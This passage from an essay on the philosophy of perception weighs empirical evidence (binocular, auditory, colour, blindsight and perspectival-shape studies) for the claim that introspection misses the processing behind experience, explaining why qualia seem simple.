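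Blur is the most difficult case for transparency. Fred Dretske, another defender, proposed that blurred vision represents objects as having fuzzy edges. Smith replies that we can see things that do have fuzzy edges, such as clouds, perfectly clearly. If a short-sighted person's vision gradually became perfect, she would not think the objects around her were changing. Blur also differs from being hidden behind a tree, because nothing is blurred unless somebody is seeing it. Blur may be a relation between the object and the viewer, but one side of that relation is the viewer's own seeing.

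According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), David Bourget has a better proposal, which is that a blurred experience lacks some of the content that a sharper experience of the same scene would have. Without her glasses, Eloise gets less information about where the edge of the trunk is, rather than false information that the trunk has no sharp edge. This explains how blur differs from fuzziness without adding any mental paint, but not yet how she knows that the fault lies in her eyes and not in the tree. She may infer it from the fact that everything is blurred, or her visual system may somehow register that its information is poor. Either way, she has learned something about her own current state.

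Dretske explains how someone could learn about her experience without attending to it. A driver finds out how much fuel is left by looking at the gauge, not at the tank. In the same way, Eloise finds out that she is having an experience of a tree by looking at the tree. Dretske calls this *displaced perception*, and it still counts as introspection in the broad sense.

Kriegel doubts that displaced perception can cover every case. Asked to spell "elephant" mentally and then to say what the letters looked like, Kriegel answered that they were pinkish-white small capitals. No such letters were in the room, so Kriegel could not have learned about the imagery by perceiving them. Kriegel argues that attending to the letters is just attending to what the imagery represents, which is a property of the experience. Kriegel therefore accepts the modest claim that introspection finds only the contents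 of experiences, but rejects the radical claim that it finds only external things. Harman can reply that the letters are *intentional objects*, things that a state represents whether or not they exist, like the fountain that an explorer looks for in vain. Chrisley and Sloman prefer to explain talk of such objects in terms of states of a virtual machine, which do exist.

These cases are consistent with a modest version of premise 2. People can find out what some of their perceptual states represent, and sometimes how well those states are working. The evidence does not settle whether they do so by attending to the states themselves, and it gives little support to the idea that they are aware of mental paint.

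### Perceived qualities in place of inner states

Suppose that Harman is right and that even the modest form concedes too much. Premises 2 and 3 could then be rewritten so that they mention only the world as it appears:

- Perception makes an agent aware of qualities that its perceptual states represent objects as having.
- It does not make the agent aware of how those states come to represent these qualities.

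The new version explains apparent simplicity about as well as the old one. The red that the woman sees on the tomato seems to be a plain property of its skin, unrelated to anything else. If her visual system works out the colour by comparing signals but does not represent the comparisons, the colour will seem to have no parts. The hidden processing is the same in both versions, but the thing that seems simple is now a surface rather than a state of hers.

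Similarities between colours suggest that processing shapes the qualities people find in objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Pautz argues that blue looks more like purple than like green, although blue and green surfaces reflect light more similarly than blue and purple surfaces do. He holds that the apparent similarities match brain activity better than they match the surfaces. Some defenders of transparency reply that vision may misrepresent how similar the surfaces are. That reply is compatible with the rewritten argument, since someone comparing blue and purple cloth cannot tell by looking that part of the resemblance comes from her own visual system.

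The rewritten argument has more trouble explaining why experience seems private. A tomato's colour is there for anyone to see, and people have a public word for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who sees a green after-image. He can say that it looks green, but when a friend asks what it is like to experience that green, he has no answer. A defender of transparency can say that he has no answer because he can learn from introspection only that he is having an experience and what it represents. But that does not explain why he believes the experience has a further quality that he cannot put into words. The rewritten argument needs to explain that belief, and premise 4, which says that people take what introspection does not show as absent, would if anything lead him to deny that there is such a quality.

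## What people can and cannot notice in their own perception

Harman and his critics relied mostly on reports of what they noticed in their own experience. Experiments can check such reports by controlling what reaches a person's senses, measuring how it affects her behaviour and comparing that with what she says. So far the results support premise 3, that people lack access to the mechanisms of perception, much better than premise 2, that they can inspect some of perception's intermediate states.

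### A delay heard as a direction

When a phone rings to someone's left, the sound reaches her left ear slightly before her right. The largest useful delay for a human head is about 600 microseconds (millionths of a second), according to Carr and MacLeod (2010), in *Microseconds Matter*. They add that people can tell apart sounds whose directions differ by only about two degrees. If the delay grows roughly with the sine of the angle from straight ahead, a shift of two degrees changes it by

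600 × sin 2° ≈ 21 microseconds.

Specialised cells in the brainstem detect these delays, although a single nerve impulse can last a millisecond or more. The ability is common. *Web-based psychoacoustics* (Mok, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) found that online volunteers using their own headphones were about as sensitive to the delays as people tested in laboratories.

When a sound reaches one ear slightly later than the other, listeners hear a shift in its position rather than a delay. In *Relating age and hearing loss to monaural, bilateral, and binaural temporal sensitivity*, Gallun, McMillan and colleagues (2014) tested 78 adults with sounds lasting four milliseconds. When such a sound reaches both ears at once, a listener with normal hearing hears it in the middle of her head. If it reaches the right ear slightly late, she still hears one sound, but further to the left. With clicks,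 people can hear two sounds only when the delay exceeds about one millisecond, according to *Binaural Fusion and Listening Effort in Children Who Use Bilateral Cochlear Implants*.

People need a much longer gap to say which of two sounds came first. *Event timing in human vision* reports about 20 milliseconds for trained listeners and up to 60 for untrained ones. Even trained listeners therefore need roughly a thousand times the delay that can shift a sound's apparent direction. The tasks differ, so the ratio is only a loose comparison, but the listener seems unlikely to be noticing the smaller delay and just failing to mention it. If she has read about hearing, she can infer from the phone's direction that its sound reached her left ear first. She would be applying a theory to what she hears, and someone without the theory could locate the phone equally well.

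### Which eye saw it?

Each eye sends its own signals to the brain, and some cells in the primary visual cortex respond to only one eye. Yet people with normal vision see a single scene and usually cannot tell which eye a given part of it came from unless they close one eye.

Schwarzkopf, Schindler and Rees (2010), in *Knowing with Which Eye We See*, tested how well people can tell which eye is receiving an image. Participants saw a flickering striped patch with one eye and plain grey with the other. The two images fused into one, and participants had to say which eye had received the stripes. They were right 57.3 per cent of the time for broad stripes and 65.5 per cent for finer ones, but only the second score was reliably above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also scanned participants' brains and tried to identify the stimulated eye from the pattern of activity in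 the primary visual cortex. They succeeded with the broad stripes, where participants had done worse, but failed with the fine ones.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues concluded that people do not use this pattern to judge which eye is seeing. They suspect that any success comes from a cruder signal, such as a difference in overall activity. People sometimes report strain in the stimulated eye, which might also help them guess. The study analysed only eight participants, and the difference between broad and fine stripes was not statistically reliable in either the scans or the judgements, so the mismatch between the two is suggestive at best.

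Another small experiment gave people a reason to use information about which eye had received an image. In *Visuospatial Sequence Learning without Seeing* (2010), targets could appear in four places, but these looked like two places when the images from the two eyes fused. Participants could have worked out where a target really was if they knew which eye had received it, but they got 50 per cent right for one pair of locations and 48 per cent for the other.

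Researchers still dispute whether information about which eye received an image can affect behaviour when people cannot report it. Fuentes and Valle-Inclán (2026), in *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access*, ran three experiments with 48 participants in total. A white square flashed to one eye, and participants pressed a key as soon as they saw a letter H, which appeared to the same eye or the other. When the letter followed the square by a tenth of a second, participants responded between 7 and 13 milliseconds faster if both had appeared to the same eye. In a separate test of 60 trials, no participant scored above 55 per cent at saying which eye had received a letter. Fuentes and Valle-Inclán inferred that signals the participants could not consciously identify had guided their attention.

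Gayet (2026), in *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage*, offers a simpler explanation. A flash to one eye temporarily strengthens that eye's signals relative to the other's, so a letter shown to the same eye has an advantage even without attention. Gayet also doubts that the participants had no access to the information, because a separate test can miss awareness that comes and goes during the main task, and other experiments have found that people can sometimes identify which eye was stimulated.

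The scores on that test are a little strange. Someone who guesses on 60 two-way questions has about an 18 per cent chance of getting more than 55 per cent right, so about nine of 48 guessers should have passed that mark. Scores would cluster near 50 per cent if many participants kept pressing the same key and each eye received the same number of letters, but then the test would be a poor measure of what they could tell.

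Gayet's explanation does not undermine premise 3. If a flash changes the balance between the eyes, the viewer still sees only the result of that processing. The evidence does count against a stronger claim, that people have *no* access to which eye is seeing, since they have a little, and how much varies from person to person.

### A new colour

People see colour using three types of *cone*, a receptor cell in the retina. The L, M and S cones respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths, respectively. As *It's not easy seeing green* explains, a single cone cannot distinguish a change in wavelength from a change in brightness, so colour vision depends on comparing the responses of different types of cone. In ordinary life, M cones never respond alone, because any light that excites them also excites L cones, S cones or both.

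In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025), Fong, Doyle and colleagues tried to excite M cones alone. They classified 1,000 to 2,000 cones by type in a patch of each participant's retina. A laser system then tracked eye movements and aimed tiny pulses of light at the M cones. Participants saw a small square, slightly to one side of where they were looking, in a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before. The researchers named the colour "olo".

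Five participants made 222 colour matches across the study. When they compared olo with the closest colour that a single wavelength could produce, they all had to add white light to olo to make the two match. They rated olo's saturation at 4 out of 4, while the single-wavelength colours averaged 2.9. As a control, the researchers sometimes aimed each pulse about two cones away from its target, and the square then took on the laser's ordinary colour. The method did not isolate the M cones perfectly. Fong and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the light that cones absorbed went to neighbours of the intended cell.

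The participants called the new colour "teal", "green" or "green, a little blue". These words describe how it looked, which gave no indication that one type of cone was responding more than usual. When the pulses missed, the participants saw another colour rather than a badly aimed laser. In a further test with a green laser, they reported red or orange lines on a blue-green or green background when the aim was right, and a plain yellow-green square when it was wrong.

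Three of the five participants were co-authors of the study. They did not know which condition they were in on a given trial, but they knew what the laser was for, so they could have inferred from an unusually vivid teal that it was hitting the M cones. They would have needed a theory to infer this, like the listener who knows about the delay between her ears. No one asked participants to guess the cause of what they saw, so the study does not directly test premise 3. But it shows how someone could become acquainted with a new quality without learning anything from it about what was new in her retina.

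### Confident reports of the wrong cause

People who cannot tell which eye is seeing can at least say that they are guessing. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described people who confidently explained their own behaviour but seemed to be wrong. In the best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it might have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

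Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their choices by relying on common beliefs about what influences a choice, such as the feel of the fabric, rather than by observing how they chose. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who had only heard about a situation tended to give the same explanations as the people in it. They accepted that people know a good deal about their current sensations and what they are attending to. Their distinction between contents, which people can report, and processes, which they cannot, is close to the distinction between premises 2 and 3.

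Two criticisms limit what we can conclude from the stocking experiment. In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied that many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson relied on compared separate groups of people. Someone who has been in only one group cannot be expected to know how she would have behaved in the other. This criticism applies less well to the shoppers, who all saw the same row. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that the shoppers may have worked along the row, switching to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. With identical stockings, that rule favours the last pair. The shoppers' immediate reason for choosing would then have been a judgement about quality, as they said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of comparison.

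If Newell and Shanks are right, the shoppers were less mistaken than they seemed, though they still failed to notice that the order affected their choices. But choosing stockings is not much like seeing a colour, so the experiment is better evidence that people overlook some influences on their judgements than that they cannot inspect perceptual processing.

The line between content and process is also less sharp than Nisbett and Wilson suggested. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud can accurately report the information passing through their short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 can describe most of her steps, because each produces a result that she has to hold in mind for the next. When she recognises a face, the process is too quick for her to report any steps, and she is left with only the answer. Premise 3 is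 therefore more plausible for perception than for thought in general.

### Blindsight and the dispute about it

The people in these experiments could at least see or hear something, whereas patients with blindsight report seeing nothing in the blind part of their visual field. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits Pöppel, Held and Frost with first demonstrating the condition, in patients who could point to lights that they said they could not see.

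Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues, who introduced the term "blindsight", studied a patient known as DB. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how they asked DB to guess where a light had flashed by moving his eyes to the place. His eye movements corresponded only weakly to the lights' positions. He did much better when he pointed with a finger, especially with larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

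Some researchers suspect that such patients see faintly and are reluctant to call it seeing. Experimenters usually measure awareness by asking whether anything appeared, and a cautious patient with a vague impression may answer "no". If they then make him choose between two answers, his caution no longer matters and the vague impression is enough to guide his choice. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* notes that this *response bias* could make degraded vision look like blindsight.

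A patient known as GY provides evidence against this explanation. According to *The nature of blindsight* (2022), blindsight patients are more sensitive when they choose between two stimuli than when they say whether one was present, even after a correction for the difference between the tasks. GY could also report what a stimulus showed when instructed to, but he fell to chance when he had to give the opposite answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left, so he could not use the information he had flexibly.

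Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys were better at choosing where a target was than at indicating whether there was one. The gap disappeared when the researchers showed barely visible targets in the unaffected half of the visual field, so blindsight in these animals differed from normal vision of faint targets.

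Other patients fit the degraded-vision account better. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) first found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient known as GR. When they then let her report degrees of clarity instead of only "seen" or "unseen", the results suggested that her successes depended on weak conscious vision.

Graded reports also show that a patient can have an impression of something without being able to use its colour, whereas GY could use information without reporting an impression. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016) describes a patient, SL, who had to say whether clearly distinguishable stimuli in her blind field were red or green. She reported a brief glimpse on 58 per cent of the trials and nothing on the rest. Her colour judgements were at chance both when she reported a glimpse (about 51 per cent correct) and when she reported nothing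 (about 50 per cent).

With so few patients, GY and GR may have different conditions. The argument about qualia doesn't depend on whether they do, because blindsight is a poor model of what premise 3 describes. DB said that he did not see the light at all, whereas someone looking at a ripe tomato sees it and lacks access only to how her visual system produced the colour.

### The ellipse in the tilted coin

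Premise 2 needs evidence that some intermediate states persist and that people can find out about them. A round coin tilted away from the viewer projects an ellipse onto her retina. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether the coin also *looks* elliptical in some sense. Eric Schwitzgebel says it looks "just plain circular", while others find the ellipse obvious.

In *Sustained Representation of Perspectival Shape* (2020), Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone addressed the dispute with an experiment. They asked people to find an elliptical coin, seen face-on, next to a circular one. The circular coin was sometimes face-on and sometimes tilted so that its outline matched the ellipse. People take longer to find a red square among red triangles than among blue ones because the red shapes share a color. If a tilted circle shares part of its appearance with an ellipse, it should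 slow the search in the same way.

The tilted circle slowed people down in all nine experiments and in a tenth that followed. In *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, Morales and Firestone point to the versions that gave people the best chance to see the coins' real shapes. In one, participants had to look for a full second before answering. In others, real wooden coins stood in front of them for nearly half an hour, and everyone could identify the shapes when they weren't rushed. In one of these, people were right 98.4 per cent of the time with the face-on circle and 97.2 per cent with the tilted one, but the tilted circle still slowed them down.

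*Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived* (Burge and Burge, 2022) rejects this interpretation. When both coins are face-on, their outlines on the retina differ, so people can tell them apart by outline alone. When the circular coin is tilted, the outlines match, and people have to rely on shading, reflections or a visible rim. Burge and Burge think these cues are weaker, which would explain the slower answers without any interference from a shared appearance. Better controls could not help, because with every such cue removed, the two coins would produce the same image and nobody could tell which was which.

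Morales and Firestone reply that a visible rim or a difference in shading should make the tilted coin easier to reject. They take the point about weaker cues more seriously, and answer it with the experiments that gave people plenty of time and good views. Those experiments make it unlikely, though not impossible, that people were still struggling to see the coin's real shape, and Morales and Firestone accept that the issue is not settled.

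The two sides disagree more about the experiments than about how things appear. Burge and Burge accept that people are often aware of an elliptical shape when they look at a tilted plate. But they hold that the visual system senses this shape without *perceiving* it, because perception, as they use the term, represents the plate itself and how it is placed relative to the viewer. Premise 2 could be true whether the shape is perceived or only sensed.

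Another criticism bears more directly on introspection. In *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search* (2023), Henke and Weksler accept that the visual system registers the elliptical outline but question whether the outline has to be conscious to slow people down. When someone looks for a green T among 21 letters, seven of them green, her visual system can screen out the other colours before she examines any letter, leaving her only seven to check. When she looks for an elliptical coin, it might likewise use outlines to select possible ellipses. She would then have to check both coins if the circular one was tilted, but only the elliptical one if the circular one was face-on.

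Henke and Weksler admit that they have no independent evidence that this screening uses projected outlines. As a test, they suggest showing tilted coins so briefly that people do not consciously see them. If those coins caused no delay, the original effect would be more likely to have depended on how the coins looked.

Henke and Weksler point out that people can also report the coin's projected outline when asked. These reports are roughly right but tend to fall between the projected shape and the real one. This is good evidence that people have access to some information about the projection, but weaker evidence that they read the outline off an intermediate state, because they might construct it when asked. The philosopher Robert Briscoe suggests that they imagine a flat shape that would exactly cover the coin.

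### Consciousness at the intermediate level

If people are aware of how a coin looks from a particular angle, consciousness might belong to the middle stages of perception. The linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed this in *Consciousness and the Computational Mind* (1987), and the philosopher Jesse Prinz developed the idea in *The Conscious Brain* (2012). Early visual processing deals with small edges and contrasts, and late processing identifies an object, such as a chair, from any angle. A person looking at a chair instead experiences a set of connected surfaces seen from one side, which Jackendoff argued corresponds to an intermediate level of processing. He argued that people listening to speech are similarly more aware of the sounds of words than of acoustic details or abstract meanings.

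Prinz added a role for attention, because intermediate processing can also happen unconsciously. He proposed that an intermediate representation becomes conscious when attention makes it available to *working memory*, the short-term store people use for reasoning and report.

Jackendoff and Prinz's theory is about which perceptual states are conscious, while premise 2 is about which states a person can find out about by introspection. A young child could attend to a chair, and so have a conscious intermediate representation of it, without thinking about how the chair looks to her. Harman could accept that her conscious states are at the intermediate level and still insist that she can attend only to the chair. Conversely, people might be able to inspect intermediate states even if consciousness depended on something else, such as Sloman and Chrisley's meta-management layer.

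In *Introspective Insecurity*, Bayne imagines experiences occurring inside an early part of the visual system that works out texture or colour, where the person could not single them out or think about them in any way. He finds it plausible that these would not be her experiences at all, and would belong at most to that part of the system. He also finds it implausible that only creatures capable of introspection have experiences. Prinz's theory is compatible with both views, since it requires a state to be available to working memory but does not require the creature to think about it.

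The coin experiments do not test this theory directly, because the intermediate level Jackendoff had in mind includes the distance and slant of visible surfaces. It could therefore represent the coin as a circle leaning away from the viewer. That representation would depend on the viewer's point of view but would not contain a flat ellipse.

### How far the evidence supports each premise

Premise 1 is the most secure. A listener can hear that the phone is on her left only because her brain registers the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other, and a viewer can see olo only because his brain compares signals from different cones. No critic of the coin experiments denies that vision has intermediate stages.

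How well the evidence supports premise 3 depends on which mechanism the premise refers to. Even Bayne, who defends a fairly optimistic view of introspection, says it is "clearly not" a source of information about the neural basis of consciousness. The evidence for hidden processing is also strong for fast perceptual tasks, although the experiments on the two eyes show that access can be poor without being absent. The evidence for hidden effects is weaker, since it comes here from the stockings study, which has another explanation, and from blindsight, where patients do not report the state whose effects are in question.

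The evidence for premise 2 is moderate. People can report the outline of a tilted coin, and the search experiments suggest that information about the outline persists even after they know the coin's real shape. Neither finding establishes that they learn about the outline by attending to a state of their own. The long disagreement about the coin is another reason for caution, since people who introspect professionally have given opposite answers. Bayne's distinction between singling out an experience and classifying it correctly suggests a possible explanation. Schwitzgebel and his opponents may be attending to the same appearance and disagreeing about whether "elliptical" is the right word for it.

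None of these experiments tests premise 4, the tendency to assume that something is absent when introspection does not show it. People who cannot tell which eye received a letter do not usually conclude that neither eye did.

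## Why experience looks simple

A person can judge that red has no parts just by looking for parts and finding none, without any theory about her brain. Apparent simplicity is therefore the most favourable case for premise 4, the tendency to assume that whatever we do not find by introspection is absent. If the argument cannot explain why a highly structured state seems simple, it is unlikely to explain anything harder.

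### Blue and yellow powder

A fine mixture of yellow and blue powder looks green. Leibniz, in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), thought that someone looking at it senses only yellow and blue, in grains too small to notice separately, and invents the green herself. He believed that with all colours and smells, we really perceive tiny shapes and motions, too numerous to attend to one by one.

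Leibniz called knowledge of this kind *confused*. Someone has confused knowledge of red if she can recognise it but cannot list the marks by which she tells it from other colours, even though it has such marks. An assayer knows gold better, because she can list tests, including weight and colour, that distinguish it from every similar metal. But she cannot list further marks by which she recognises the colour. Leibniz argued that red must have marks because it has causes. This argument is weak, since a complicated process can have a simple result, as when a jury argues for a week and returns a one-word verdict.

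The powder is also a poor model because it shows that an object can have structure a viewer misses, whereas Leibniz needed to show that her perception has structure she misses. At arm's length, light from many grains lands on the same receptor in the eye, so the yellow and the blue never arrive separately. Much of that light has passed through grains of both kinds, which together absorb most wavelengths except the green ones. The viewer therefore probably has no separate sensations of yellow and blue to overlook.

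He later gave a better comparison, with distant objects that look round because we cannot see their corners. A square tower several miles away looks round because its blurred outline matches that of a round tower. Missing detail can therefore produce a definite appearance, at least when the remaining detail fits a simpler object.

### Where the "not" goes

David Armstrong used the headless woman, the stage trick described earlier, to answer an objection to materialism. Critics had pointed out that mental processes do not seem to be processes in the brain, just as sounds do not seem to be vibrations in the air. Armstrong's *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968) accepts that materialism seems false to us, but argues that we should expect this if materialism is true.

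The trick works because the audience slides from one claim to another:

- I do not perceive that the woman has a head.
- I perceive that the woman does not have a head.

In general, the slide is from "I do not perceive that X is Y" to "I perceive that X is not Y", which moves the "not" from the perceiving to the thing perceived. For example, someone who does not perceive that her experience of red is made up of parts may conclude that she perceives it to have none.

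Inferring that something is absent because one does not notice it is invalid, but people do it every day and are usually right. The inference is reliable when a person would notice the thing if it were there, as when someone looks for milk in the fridge. It fails on stage because the cloth over the woman's head matches the backdrop, so the audience does not notice it. According to premise 3, it also fails in introspection, because a person would not find the processing behind her experience of red even if there were a great deal of it.

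This partly answers Chalmers's objection that a person does not look headless when a tall stranger blocks your view of their head. You can see the stranger, so you know that you would not see the head even if it were there. Someone who examines her experience of red notices nothing in the way. But an unnoticed obstacle does not explain why people make the mistake more readily about colours than about beliefs, and the philosopher François Kammerer doubts that missing information could produce such an appearance at all.

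One can accept Armstrong's diagnosis without denying that experience exists. *Headlessness without Illusions* (2020) defends a similar account, in which consciousness seems so puzzling because introspection is opaque, and still holds that experience is real.

### Blue as a position

Armstrong's model explains the mistake but gives little detail about what introspection misses. In *Killing the Observer*, the philosopher Thomas W. Clark (2005) makes a more specific proposal about the senses. He treats basic sensory qualities as the first representations that perception builds, which later stages combine into representations of whole objects. On his account, the blue of a mouse pad corresponds to a set of values on several dimensions. Together these values fix its position in a space of possible colours, and its position relative to the other colours makes it this blue rather than another.

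The visual system uses these values, but it does not represent them *as* values or represent their dimensions. Clark thinks such a representation would be useless, because an animal needs to know about the things around it, not about how it encodes their colours. A person therefore cannot find out by looking what makes blue look the way it does to her. Clark remarks that she cannot walk round the blue to see it from the other side, as she can with a blue chair. The way blue looks seems not to depend on anything else, and it seems that some other hue could have done the same job.

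Clark gives a different explanation of why a patch of colour looks the same all over. The cream paint on a door varies slightly from place to place, but the colour system has limited resolution and assigns the same values to every point within a small area. The representation therefore contains no variation within that area for the viewer to notice.

Like Harman, Clark denies that people observe their own experiences. The blue the viewer attends to belongs to the mouse pad as her senses represent it, so the proposal fits the version of the argument that is only about the world as it appears.

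A harder problem for Clark is that some colours look simpler than others. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but there is a yellow that looks neither reddish nor greenish. If people had no access to the structure of their colour representations, orange should look as simple as yellow. The light itself does not explain the difference, because a single wavelength of about 600 nanometres looks orange, while a blend of red and green light can look pure yellow. Some later stage of vision must therefore make only certain relations between colours available. Clark accepts that people can say how a colour relates to its neighbours, and denies only that they can say anything more about it. This explains why people eventually cannot analyse a colour any further, but not why they reach that point sooner with yellow than with orange.

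### From 31 numbers to three

Some of the structure in light disappears before the brain has any chance to represent it. To describe the light reaching one spot on the retina, we can measure its intensity every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, which gives 31 numbers, s₁ to s₃₁. To a good approximation, each type of cone adds up these intensities after weighting them by its sensitivity at each wavelength. For the L cones, with sensitivities l₁ to l₃₁, the response is

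L = l₁s₁ + l₂s₂ + … + l₃₁s₃₁.

The M and S cones have similar equations with different weights. Three equations can fix only three of the 31 dimensions along which the light can vary, which leaves 28 independent ways to change the spectrum without altering any of the three responses.

Suppose a green light produces a response of 4 in the L cones and 5 in the M cones, and a red light produces 4 and 1. These numbers are made up, but their proportions are realistic. The S cones barely respond to either light. Together the two lights produce 8 and 6. If a yellow light of a single wavelength also produces 8 and 6, it will look identical to the mixture, even though the mixture doesn't contain that wavelength.

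The figure of 28 lost dimensions depends on how finely we sample the spectrum. Measuring every 5 nanometres gives 61 numbers and 58 lost dimensions. Most natural surfaces also reflect light in smooth patterns that differ from one another in far fewer ways than this. Whatever the number, better introspection could not recover the difference between the yellow light and the mixture, because the viewer's brain never received it. She would have to take a new measurement, for example by passing both lights through a prism.

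Loss at the receptors makes the viewer's state simpler than the light, so she is right if she judges that the yellow is less complicated than a list of 31 intensities. The argument about qualia depends on cases in which she judges a state to be simpler than it is. Those cases require information that is still in her brain but that she cannot access, so loss at the receptors does not explain them.

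The next stage of colour vision has information of this kind, because its cells respond roughly to the sum of the L and M signals and to the difference between them. For the yellow light, the sum is 14 and the difference is 2. Half of 14 + 2 gives the original L signal, 8, and half of 14 − 2 gives the original M signal, 6. Real cells are noisy and do not calculate exact sums, so the recovery would be imperfect, but much of the information survives. Yet a viewer who sees yellow cannot report that her M cones are responding three-quarters as strongly as her L cones. Premise 3 is about this second kind of limit.

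### Measuring what is lost

Information theory provides a way to state how much of a state fails to reach a later stage. The *entropy* of a variable X, written H(X), is the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to specify which value it has:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If a woman is equally likely to see any of eight shades, the entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one shade in eight. Now suppose that she has only two colour words, each covering four of the shades. Someone who hears her word still has four shades to choose between, which takes another two questions. This remaining uncertainty is the *conditional entropy* of X given Y, where Y is her word:

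H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y) = 2 bits.

*Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states* (Ji, Elmoznino et al., 2024) uses these quantities to define the richness and ineffability of a conscious state. Richness is the state's entropy, and ineffability is its conditional entropy given a later state, such as a memory or a verbal report. On this definition, the woman's experience has two bits of ineffability. If she had a separate word for each shade, her experience would have none.

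Ji and colleagues then consider where information might be lost. The first place is working memory, which they model with *attractors*, stable states towards which a system settles, as a marble rolls to the bottom of whichever bowl it lands in. They give the example of an artificial neural network trained to store whether the latest signal on each of three channels was positive or negative. It developed eight attractors, one for each combination. Many different paths end at the same attractor, so the endpoint carries less information than the path. They propose that only the endpoint lasts long enough to reach the processes behind speech and long-term memory.

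Information is lost a second time when the person speaks. If she says she saw a fat cat, her listener doesn't learn its colour or pose. A message of n characters, each from a set of 256, carries at most 8n bits, whereas the brain state that produced it involves billions of neurons. The message depends on the experience only through the attractor, so it can't preserve more information about the experience than the attractor did.

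Conditional entropy can be low even when a listener has misunderstood the speaker. If Bob thinks about Beethoven whenever Alice thinks about tennis, each thought predicts the other, but Bob has not understood her. For communication between people, Ji and colleagues therefore prefer *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a particular state. They argue that the program needed to reconstruct Alice's experience from Bob's gets longer as their brains become less alike.

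This account makes it very plausible that words lose information about perceptual states, but it gives weaker support to the claim that experience is richer than working memory. In the model, an experience is some function of the whole path, so it can contain at most as much information as the path, and it might contain no more than the attractor at the end. Ji and colleagues leave open exactly which states are conscious, so that people on both sides of the dispute about whether experience exceeds working memory can use the model.

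Entropy also depends on the range of possible states rather than the structure of the actual one. A needle that can stop at any of about a million positions on a dial takes about 20 bits to describe, but each reading is a single position. An elaborate wallpaper pattern has zero entropy if no other pattern could have been there. Kolmogorov complexity comes closer to measuring structure because it depends on the pattern itself, but it would still assign about 20 bits to a typical needle position. A high score on either measure therefore does not mean that an experience has parts someone could fail to notice.

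Ji and colleagues try to explain why an experience seems "worth a thousand words", which is almost the opposite of seeming simple. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) also starts from the complexity of experience, and traces the hard problem to our frustration at how much of it we fail to put into words. A system can feel that words leave something out only if it somehow registers the lost information, which Ji and colleagues think a brain could do. Experience may seem rich in some cases and simple in others. The view from a window seems too detailed to describe, while a small patch of the sky seems to have no further detail to describe. Information loss could explain both if the brain registers what it leaves out of the scene but not what it leaves out of the patch, though nobody has shown that it does.

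### Overtones and wetness

People can learn to find the parts of a few experiences that seem simple. A plucked string tuned to 220 hertz (vibrations per second) also vibrates at 440, 660, 880 and so on, but most listeners hear one note with a certain tone colour. In the 1860s the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described how to hear the higher vibrations, or *overtones*, separately. The listener first plays the overtone softly on its own, then plays the full note and tries to keep hearing the same pitch in it. With practice she can pick out several overtones without playing them first.

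She succeeds because different places along a membrane in the inner ear respond most strongly to different frequencies, so the lower overtones reach the brain as partly separate signals. Cones do not separate the wavelengths of light in this way. Two notes played together still sound like two notes, but no amount of practice will reveal the red and the green in a yellow mixture. Helmholtz also used hollow resonators that the listener held to her ear, each of which strengthened one frequency. A resonator changes the sound that reaches her, whereas playing the overtone first changes only what she can pick out of the full note.

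Helmholtz thought that people miss overtones because they use sounds to identify things. The overtones help a listener recognise a violin, and she then has no reason to attend to them one by one. This resembles Clark's point about colour, except that here the information is available to anyone who listens for it.

It is less certain that the trained listener has discovered parts that her earlier experience already had, because training might have replaced a simple experience with a complex one. Her ear was already separating the frequencies, so her *perceptual state* had this structure before she noticed it. But someone who thinks experiences are exactly as they seem could say that her earlier experience was simple.

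Human skin seems to have no humidity receptors, though many insects do. People appear to feel wetness by combining temperature with pressure and friction. The psychologist Madison Bentley reported in 1900 that a finger could feel wet inside a thin rubber covering that kept it dry. A gloved hand in cold washing-up water can feel wet too, because cold and even pressure are enough to produce the sensation.

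Unlike the overtones, cold and pressure are easy to notice separately, but people don't notice that the feeling of wetness consists of them. Learning this corrects the belief that wetness is a basic sensation, but the hand in the glove still feels wet.

Both cases show that people do judge complex perceptual states to be simple, which bears on the formula given at the start for weighing evidence. They don't show how often this happens, because writers choose them for being striking. Also, nobody has trained themselves to find the ingredients of pure yellow, so the case for hidden structure there depends on what physiologists have learned about the visual system. A sceptic can reply that the structure they found is in the causes of the experience, not in the experience itself.

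### Pink all the way through

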